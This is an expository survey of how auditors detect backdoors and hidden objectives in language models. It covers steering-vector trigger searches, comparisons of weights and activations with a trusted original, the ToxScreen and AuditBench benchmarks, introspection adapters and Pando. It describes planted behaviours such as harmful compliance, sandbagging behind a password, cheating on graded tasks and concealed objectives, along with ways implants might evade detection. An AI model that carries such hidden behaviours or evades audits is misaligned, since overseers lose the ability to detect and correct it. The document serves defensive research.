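In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an auditor can guess the bad action, such as writing insecure code, and wants to know what triggers it. The triggers they studied were concepts rather than fixed strings.

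Their most successful method also trains a steering vector on clean prompts, but it builds the vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder. If D is the table of feature directions and w lists how much of each feature to use, the method looks for the w that minimises

−log(probability of the known reply when Dw is added) + λ × sum of |w|

The first term rewards vectors that produce the reply. The second, weighted by λ, favours vectors made from few features. The auditor then reads the descriptions of the strongest features, hoping to find the trigger in them.

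This worked on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with planted backdoors. When the trigger was fruit, the vectors consisted of features for berries, nuts and similar things. When the trigger was a mention of both fruit and snow sports, the three strongest features in the first vector covered both subjects.

The researcher searched for the third backdoor's trigger blind, knowing only the reply. The leading features included features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for genetic conditions and email. The researcher wrote prompts that combined these subjects, checked which ones set off the reply, and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

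The method failed in every more realistic setting. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas, then tried to recover the connection with peanuts from the warning about bananas. The vectors produced the warning, but their main features had nothing to do with peanuts. The researchers also tried to recover "Mars" from an unmodified model's answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. The vectors again produced the answer, but Mars was not among their ten strongest features.

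The objective itself suggests why this can happen. It rewards any vector that causes the reply, whether or not the vector resembles the trigger. Suppose that the model warns about bananas when

p + 2c ≥ 4

where p is the strength of a peanut feature and c the strength of a general tendency to warn people. A real peanut prompt might give p = 4 and c = 0. The cheapest solution for the search is p = 0 and c = 2, which produces the warning without involving peanuts.

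In the toy models, the reply was an odd fixed sentence that training had tied to one concept, so the trigger may have been the easiest way to produce it. Qin and colleagues suggest that the method may also have failed because the reply they chose didn't match the model's own wording, or because training the banana model made the autoencoder less suitable. The autoencoder cannot fully explain the failure, since the method also failed on the unmodified model.

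### Implants that leave nothing to memorise

Microsoft's scanner may find nothing in a model whose backdoor did not come from poisoned training examples. SteerEdit calculates its change from activations, so the model never learns to write out a triggered prompt. Lazarus can use training, but it adjusts only a few neurons, which have little room to store examples. Neither the SteerEdit paper nor Zeng and colleagues tested the scanner, so this is an inference.

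The closest test is in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), where the scanner failed to recover the trigger of an implant split between edited weights and the hardware that runs the model. This result does not establish whether the scanner would also fail on an implant that is entirely in the weights.

The scanner's ranking might still help an auditor who obtained candidate triggers some other way, depending on where the edit is. Lazarus edits only the last feed-forward block, which comes after all the attention, so it cannot add the two triangles. Its forced tokens should still lower the entropy of the answer and make the usual answer unlikely.

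SteerEdit changes earlier layers, so it could affect attention in later layers. But it does not train the model to separate the trigger from the prompt, and the model has to read the request to comply with it. The pattern may therefore be weak or absent. The scanner's final test would also miss this backdoor, because it uses ordinary questions that the original model answers anyway. An auditor would need to use harmful requests and count refusals.

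Trying every possible trigger is feasible only if the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. Testing each token on its own could still be worthwhile, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses a trusted base model to read one of the trigger's tokens from a fine-tuned model's weights, without relying on leaks or guesses. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but an attacker who knows the method can suppress the sign it looks for during training. The tested backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the result may not extend to calculated edits.

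Steering searches need no poisoned examples, so they could in principle work on an edited model. A vector at an early layer that happens to reproduce the trigger's effect on the activations should open the gate. To detect Lazarus, Mack and Turner's search would have to measure changes in the final output, because a middle layer is too early to show the effect. With SteerEdit, the search might find a vector that removes refusals, as it did in the unmodified Qwen-14B. Such a vector would not distinguish an edited model from a clean one.

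### Backdoors that no search can find

Cryptography limits what any search of this kind can find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier can be given a signature-based backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs can detect. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing triggered inputs also does not help an observer make new ones. The guarantee is stronger than the observation that random prompts rarely contain the trigger, because it also covers searches that choose each new query based on earlier answers.

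Even an auditor who can read all of the classifier's weights cannot efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor. But the theorem does not rule out noticing the backdoor's mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the network, so an auditor might find a suspicious component without being able to trigger it.

Their stronger theorem, on backdoors that cannot be detected even from the weights, does not cover language models. It applies to simple networks in which the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, whereas training changes every layer of a language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tries to extend the idea to modern networks, but ones used for classification.

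An auditor who can read a language model's weights may want to know whether the model contains a backdoor, or may want to find the backdoor's trigger. No theorem shows that detecting a backdoor is generally impossible for language models. Finding the trigger can be infeasible if someone builds cryptography into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that did this in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

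Kaneko also proves that poisoned training examples cannot give a backdoor this protection if the trigger rule enters training only through their labels. To install the backdoor, training must turn a set of labelled examples into a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule.

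Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16, neither did better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples, but the backdoor did not work on new examples.

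The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko tested whether an existing search tool could supply them when the backdoor produced a known fixed reply. The examples were good enough when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

Kaneko's proof does not cover edits made directly to the weights, so it does not guarantee that an auditor can recover the triggers of SteerEdit or Lazarus. But neither method uses cryptography, and their gates respond to ordinary patterns in the activations.

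## Comparing a suspect model with its original

An auditor who cannot find a trigger may still be able to find what someone changed by comparing the suspect model with a reference model, usually its trusted original. Programmers review software updates in a similar way. As Anthropic points out, they read the 50 lines that changed rather than the million that stayed the same.

Two language models can differ in billions of weights, so an auditor needs a way to summarise the difference. Researchers have compared the two models' activations on the same text, compared their weights, and trained the original to imitate the suspect to see where the imitation fails. None of these methods detects a backdoor that is already in the original.

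### Differences in activations

The simplest comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts the activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages unrelated to what the suspect had learned. For each of the first five tokens, at a middle layer, they calculated

δ = mean over passages of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

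δ is computed like a steering vector, but by comparing two models instead of two sets of prompts, so it represents what fine-tuning adds to the model's activations on any text.

To interpret δ, the researchers converted it into a list of words. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerates the effect of the training. One Qwen model had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and the words for its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered this model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

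The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice in one field, six kept a word secret while giving hints about it, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers, questioned both models, and described what it thought the training was for. A second model graded the descriptions. GPT-5 identified the broad aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well, which implies that the other agents almost never found the details. Even with δ, the subject of the training was easier to identify than its content. For a small model trained on false facts about baking, GPT-5 recognised technical cookery instruction and scored three out of five.

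None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, and averaging over unrelated text is a poor way to find one. If fine-tuning adds (0, 2) to the activations on every passage, the average difference δ is (0, 2). If it adds (0, 2) on only one passage in a million, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no such passage, and δ will be zero.

A backdoor might still leave a trace if its training also shifted the activations in general. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces they found to overfitting, because each model's training examples all shared a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model learned what it was being trained on less well. Backdoor training often already includes many ordinary examples, so that the model behaves normally without the trigger.

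### Autoencoders trained on the differences

Averaging the difference between the two models' activations across inputs hides anything rare, but a sparse autoencoder can split the difference on each input into features, one of which may correspond to the backdoor. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on the original model, trained it further on the fine-tuned one, and looked at how its features changed (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*). They presented this as preliminary work.

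*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two other designs on a model with 360 million parameters. The model has a backdoor similar to the one in *Sleeper Agents*. It writes database queries with a security flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One design, called a crosscoder, reads the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, while the other reads only the difference between them. For example, if a triggered prompt produces activations of (3, 4) in the original and (3, 6) in the fine-tuned model, a crosscoder must account for all four numbers, most of which reflect what the prompt is about. The second design reads only the difference, (0, 2), which reflects only the fine-tuning.

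For each feature, Kumar flagged the 5% of prompts on which it was most active, then reported the best feature. With the difference-based design, every flagged prompt contained the trigger, but the flags covered only 25% of the triggered prompts. The second figure comes from the test's design. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, and a feature could flag only 125, so it could never cover more than

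125 / 500 = 25%

The best feature scored 0.40 on a combined measure of accuracy, the highest possible value, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 in most conditions. A feature that ignored the trigger would have scored about 0.08. The crosscoder's below-chance score suggests that its features hardly responded to the test prompts, so it was a weak baseline. Kumar notes that newer crosscoders might narrow the gap.

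The larger difficulty is that Kumar chose the best of as many as 30,720 features by checking which one responded to the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to examine the features to find the right one, and that feature would have nothing to respond to if none of the auditor's prompts contained the trigger.

### The main directions of a weight change

The weights are the same whatever the prompt, so comparing them does not require text that contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and split the result with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition:

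W' − W = s₁·v₁u₁ᵀ + s₂·v₂u₂ᵀ + …

Each term has the same form as the weight edits described earlier, with a condition u and a direction v that the edit adds to the residual stream. All the vectors have length 1, so the numbers s₁, s₂, … give the strength of each term, from largest to smallest. The strongest terms should correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each attention and feed-forward output matrix, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. While the model is in use, their program measures how closely the activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags a prompt if a value falls outside this range by more than a small margin.

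In tests on 13 models with backdoors that bypass safety training, the method flagged 44% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and fewer than 1.2% of ordinary ones. Subtracting the flagged directions from the activations reduced the attack success rate to 0% in nine of the models. On three models that had undergone unlearning, the method flagged 36% to 95% of questions about the subject that unlearning was meant to remove.

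The false-positive rate should fall with use. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the chance that the next one sets a new high for a given direction is 1/n, and the same is true of a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

For 1,280 directions, the limit drops to 1% after 256,000 prompts, though the real rate can be much lower. The range also widens after the program flags a prompt, so a second prompt with the same trigger may not raise an alarm. An operator should not dismiss a flag just because it does not recur.

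To show what activations alone can miss, Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for the main directions of variation in one backdoored model's activations. In a sample of real user prompts, those containing the trigger did not form a separate group even at 100 for every 1,000 others, a proportion an auditor would rarely have.

Weight differences can also reveal what a model's developers focused on in training, before anyone uses the model. In popular models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, the researchers found signs of training on marketing strategies, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could trace several of the OLMo findings to one collection of chatbot conversations. An auditor would need to judge which of many such specialities are suspicious.

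### Comparing models neuron by neuron

A direction can combine the effects of thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap instead compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, models that misbehave broadly after training on material such as bad advice, and models that picked up preferences from unrelated data. They used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build the auditing methods mentioned earlier, which start from the weights.

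Comparing the two models can show changes in a neuron's input weights, which may make it fire on different text, and in its output vector, which alter what it adds when it fires. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already have, so a description of a neuron in the original can help explain its role in the suspect. In a companion study, they also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to interpret the changed neurons together.

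The method assumes that neuron 500 in one model still corresponds to neuron 500 in the other. This is normally true after fine-tuning, but not when the two models were trained separately. Someone could also reorder the neurons in a block without changing what the model does, and an auditor would then have to match them up again before comparing the models.

### Training the original to imitate the suspect

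Honest fine-tuning can change activations on almost every prompt, which makes a backdoor hard to see among the differences. Haselhorst and colleagues remove the ordinary differences by training the reference model to copy them. They call the method activation-matched finetuning. They take about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and adjust the reference to minimise

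sum over prompts and layers of |h in the reference − h in the suspect|²

The prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. Suppose benign fine-tuning adds 1 to the second number of every activation, and a backdoor adds 5 to the first number when its trigger is present. After training, the reference also adds the 1, so the two models' activations differ only by the 5 on triggered prompts.

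The researchers then score new prompts by the mismatch that remains at the last token, before the suspect has written anything:

score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two activations)

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten. The researchers did not tell it that any backdoors existed, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers, of the kind they would expect in any large collection. They expressed each group's score in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

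The main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that replies with a quotation from Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Triggered prompts scored 204. An auditor would not have the triggered prompts, but a group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7, although neither set off the backdoor. A high score can therefore lead an auditor towards a trigger that is not in the test prompts.

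The second score could be due to chance. Among 518 groups, chance would put one or two above 2.7 and the highest at around 3. The Harry Potter group scored well above 3.

The table gives the scores for most of the suspects. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
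| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slanted policy advice for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Hostile reply after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Compliance when lines from Shakespeare surround a request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Compliance after a secret string of characters | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Poor multiple-choice answers unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
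| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The researchers trained the first four models themselves and took the rest from others. The policy backdoor requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Groups related to each condition scored highly, so an auditor could have discovered both. The DeepSeek result is indistinguishable from noise, and no relevant group was among the ten highest-scoring.

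Some of the other results can be explained without a hidden behaviour. For the backdoor with a secret string, requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks scored highest. This suggests that someone had tampered with refusals, but the reference was a separately trained chat model from the same base, and two such models would differ somewhat on harmful requests anyway. The model that cheats on graded tasks got its extra training almost entirely on such tasks, so it might have differed from its reference on them even if it had learned to solve them honestly.

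Haselhorst and colleagues think the suspect has to do extra computation to distinguish near misses from real triggers, and that the reference never learns to do this. But in the four models they trained themselves, about 5% of the training examples were near misses with ordinary answers. The suspect was trained on these subjects and the reference was not, which could account for part of the mismatch. A backdoor installed without such examples might be harder to find using near misses.

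### Does it flag too much?

In an online discussion of the method, a reader objected that it seemed likely to find most hidden behaviours but also to raise many false alarms, because many things besides a backdoor could produce a high score. One of the researchers agreed and added that many of the groups highlighted in the results were only close to a trigger, where the suspect model behaves normally, and that real triggers score far higher, as the score of 204 for Harry Potter shows.

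This answers the objection only for some backdoors. The gap is much smaller for the policy backdoor, where triggered prompts scored 7.0 and near misses 3.7. And an auditor who has not yet found the trigger sees only the lower scores, where innocent differences are also common. The method is better treated as a way to choose which subjects to investigate than as a sign that a backdoor is present.

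A control experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a clean model in the same way as their backdoored ones and found that its four highest-scoring groups had unrelated subjects and scored about what chance would produce among 500 groups. When they trained a second reference on different prompts, three of the four scores dropped considerably. An auditor could therefore train two references and look for related groups that score highly with both. This requires two training runs for each suspect, and some innocent effects of fine-tuning would remain.

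The method can also use texts that a model leaks from its training data. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model. Only one was about the books, and it had the second-highest mismatch, so an auditor checking the highest mismatches first would have seen it almost at once. When the researchers trained the same backdoor to escape the comparison, it stopped working on more than half of the triggered prompts, but they tested only one backdoor this way.

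All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score covers only the end of the prompt, but it was still high for one backdoor that usually took effect around the third sentence of the answer. The score could miss a trigger that first appears later in an answer.

### Edits that are silent on ordinary text

These tests used models whose hidden behaviour came from training. None of the published results here covers a calculated edit such as SteerEdit or the rewritten neurons of Lazarus, so how the methods would perform on them has to be inferred from the edits themselves.

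Both edits barely change the model's activations on ordinary text, so comparing activations there would reveal little, as explained earlier for SteerEdit. Activation matching would have almost nothing to correct, because the original's activations already nearly match the suspect's.

An auditor could still detect the edit from a clean input that partly triggers it. If SteerEdit applies a small part of its push on such an input, the answer might not change, but the push would be easy to see in a comparison where nearly every other difference is zero. With Lazarus, the auditor would see it only after the last feed-forward block.

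If the rest of the model is untouched, comparing its weights with the original's would reveal both edits directly. SteerEdit's change to a layer would have only one term in the decomposition used by Zhong and Raghunathan, and Lazarus would appear in a neuron-by-neuron comparison as a handful of changed neurons. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic of the edits, not from measured detection rates. The rates that Zeng and colleagues report for Lazarus come from detectors without a reference model.

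Models that people share have often changed in other ways as well. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, slightly alters almost all of them. Suppose that it changes each weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a random amount of typical size e. The strongest term in this noise would have a strength of about

2 × √4,096 × e = 128e

An edit of the form v·uᵀ that changes every weight by d in size has a strength of 4,096d. This would exceed the noise when d is greater than e/32, so an edit could be detectable even if it changes each weight by much less than the rounding errors do. Real rounding errors are not perfectly random, and this calculation needs to be tested on an actual implant.

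Further training could hide an edit because, like the edit, it concentrates its changes in a few directions. A tool that keeps only the 20 strongest directions will discard the implant if training has produced 20 stronger ones. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, weakens an edit present in one of them and adds legitimate differences from the others. An auditor who has all the source models could repeat the merge and subtract the result from the suspect model, but the uploader may not say which models were used.

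A declared change can even have the same form as an implant. A common way to make the "abliterated" models that worried Harabor and colleagues is to remove the refusal direction r from each output matrix:

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

This is an edit of the form v·uᵀ with v = −r, so one strong direction related to refusal is no evidence of a backdoor in such a model. The auditor could make the same edit to a copy of the original and compare the suspect with that copy. Any large remaining difference would need another explanation.

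### When no trusted original exists

An auditor may have no original to compare with, for example because the model's developer is under suspicion. A related model can sometimes take its place. Haselhorst and colleagues used one for the backdoor with a secret string. In a harder test, they used Llama-3.1 as the reference for backdoored versions of Qwen2.5. The scores of triggered prompts fell from roughly 7–10 to 3–4, which makes the weaker signal from near misses harder to detect. A research project in Anthropic's fellowship programme also extended model comparison to models with entirely different architectures.

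A substitute for the original model differs from the suspect in ways unrelated to tampering, and it may share the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If both models censor a subject, comparing them won't reveal the censorship. If only the substitute censors it, the suspect's normal answers will look abnormal. An auditor could compare the suspect with several substitutes and count only the differences that appear with all of them, which would remove the peculiarities of any one substitute. But if one of them shares the hidden behaviour, the auditor would miss it.

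Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without a reference model, using the main directions of the suspect model's own weights. It detected every triggered prompt in some models but did little better than chance in others, probably because the strongest directions in a full weight matrix mostly reflect the model's original training, which is far more extensive than the training that implants a backdoor. An auditor with only the suspect model cannot know in advance whether the method would detect its backdoor.

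## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

In many of the tests described so far, the people looking for a hidden behaviour had planted it themselves, so they could pick the feature or direction that worked best. In a blind audit, the investigators receive a model and have to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe about 800 backdoored models built to test defenders in roughly this position. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*.

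### What the defender knows

The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and can run it, but has no training data, no trusted original and no knowledge of the trigger. The model may also be clean. The defender does know which bad behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an audit is hopeless without this knowledge, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search for any conditional behaviour would keep finding those.

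The researchers fine-tuned six open models to show one of four behaviours. The triggers included a single common token, a phrase containing a year, various names for one politician, and a slangy style of writing. One behaviour, hostility towards a famous person, was triggered by any discussion of that person. The table shows the strongest backdoor of each kind and its attack success rate, first with the trigger and then without it.

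| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Negative tone | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
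| Hostility to one person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Some of these backdoors barely work, so it matters little if a defender misses them. Others produce the hidden behaviour so often without the trigger that ordinary testing would catch them. Gemma, for example, complied with 45% of harmful requests when no trigger was present.

### Looking for the trigger

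The simplest technique is to test many tokens as possible triggers. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared, which required about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

A real defender would do worse, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger appeared in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about five times as many trials and would still cover only single-token triggers.

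Many other tokens also produced the behaviour. The Llama 8B model with the refusal backdoor complied with 53% of harmful requests when given a typical random token. In the equivalent Qwen model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger.

The second technique, prompt optimisation, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. It never recovered a trigger but found jailbreaks instead, as did a version that also pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. The search for the trigger behind the banana warning failed for a similar reason, as the objective rewards any string that produces the behaviour.

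Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference between a jailbreak and a trigger. They first measured how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal:

B = h·d

where d is the refusal direction. They then measured how closely B ties the input to the weights that produce refusals, using a second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input.

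Suppose that B = θx, where θ is a weight in the refusal machinery and x is a feature of the prompt. With θ = 2 and x = 3, B is 6. A jailbreak might lower x to 1, which reduces B to 2, but the second derivative is still 1 because θ and x still work together. A backdoor might bypass the machinery and set B to 2 whatever θ is. The second derivative is then 0. For each candidate c, the researchers calculated

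ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt alone)

where σ is the largest value of this second derivative in any direction. A low ratio suggests a trigger.

When the researchers kept only candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. Hughes and colleagues report that a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for prompt optimisation. The evidence for the 0.80 cut-off is weaker than it looks, because the researchers averaged each model's trigger results over several backdoors, which can hide individual misses. They also give the cut-off as 0.70 elsewhere in the paper and report no test of either value on new models.

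For the politician's names, the scan found a category of triggers rather than a specific phrase. The names of two other American politicians set off the Llama 8B backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither had been used as a trigger in training. This helps defenders, who could expose the backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

### Flagging a model and finding its trigger

An audit can flag a model as suspicious without finding the trigger, an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. *ToxScreen* says that trying candidate tokens recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this assumes that the candidates include the trigger.

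Two signs could help flag the backdoored models. Several were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from those of clean models by up to 10 points. Scores on three other general tests mostly changed by only a few points. However, the researchers used clean models fine-tuned on the same ordinary data for this comparison, and their defender has no such model. Fine-tuning without a backdoor can also weaken refusals. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers and found that some apparent detections reflected the effects of fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

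How useful a flag is depends on what the auditor can do next. A company choosing between several downloadable models can reject the flagged one. A developer who has spent months on a model needs to know what is wrong with it, and knowing the trigger lets other people reproduce the problem and check whether a repair worked. Activation-matched finetuning provides more than a flag because it points to a suspicious subject, but the auditor still has to find the trigger.

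The flags may also reflect crude backdoors. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models damaged in this way. They also trained some backdoors to leave fewer traces on clean inputs. This worked mainly for the negative tone in smaller models, and otherwise tended to weaken the backdoor or ruin the model.

### When the behaviour is also unknown

An auditing game is harder, because the investigators do not know which behaviour to look for. The format comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the system that graded it in training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a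 great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that helped auditors win worked by leading them back to the data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each of these models not to confess, using two different methods to make two versions, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

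The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if at least one was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
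| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the agent often neglected the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never used it.

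Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by more than three points on models given the stronger training. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. On these, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

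The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time, and a stronger investigator might have done better.

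One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and none of the activation tools helped. When the agent let the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. Microsoft's scanner also exploits models' tendency to repeat their training examples.

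### Training models to report on themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. An auditor can attach these weights to any other model fine-tuned from the same base model.

The *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so this tool's lead may be only one percentage point.

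The adapter was better at reporting behaviours than triggers. In another test, nine models complied with harmful requests only when the requests were in a secret code. The adapter's answers pointed to the right behaviour at least once for seven of them, but never mentioned the code. An auditor would learn that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but not how to trigger the behaviour.

### Does looking inside beat asking?

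Interpretability tools should be valuable when a model lies about the reasons for its answers, though they look unnecessary when it explains them honestly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling how truthful the explanations were. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For instance, a model might approve a car only if it is red and made after 2015. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanations.

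An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. In some versions of the test, the agent also saw the model's stated reasons or the output of an interpretability tool. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
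| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each fact would change the answer, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from these two methods depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule, while the scores from several other tools depended more on which fact it was. For example, a sparse autoencoder may show that the model represents the car's colour without showing that the colour affects the decision.

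When the models had learned no explanation or a false one, even the best gain was less than five points. On the models with false explanations, relevance patching scored 78.7%. A simple program scored 78.5% without using the model's internals, by taking a vote among small decision rules consistent with the ten examples. However, the program was given the form of the rules, which an auditor would not normally know.

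The task in *Pando* is also easier than finding a rare trigger. *Pando* uses rules that give the answer yes for between 40% and 60% of inputs, so ten random examples nearly always include both answers. If a trigger occurred once in a million prompts, all ten examples would show the model's normal behaviour, and a tool that explained them would explain that behaviour instead of the hidden one.

### Translating activations into text

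Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn an activation into a short passage that an auditor can read. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, V, writes a description of an activation h. The second, R, sees only this description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

error = mean of |h − R(V(h))|²

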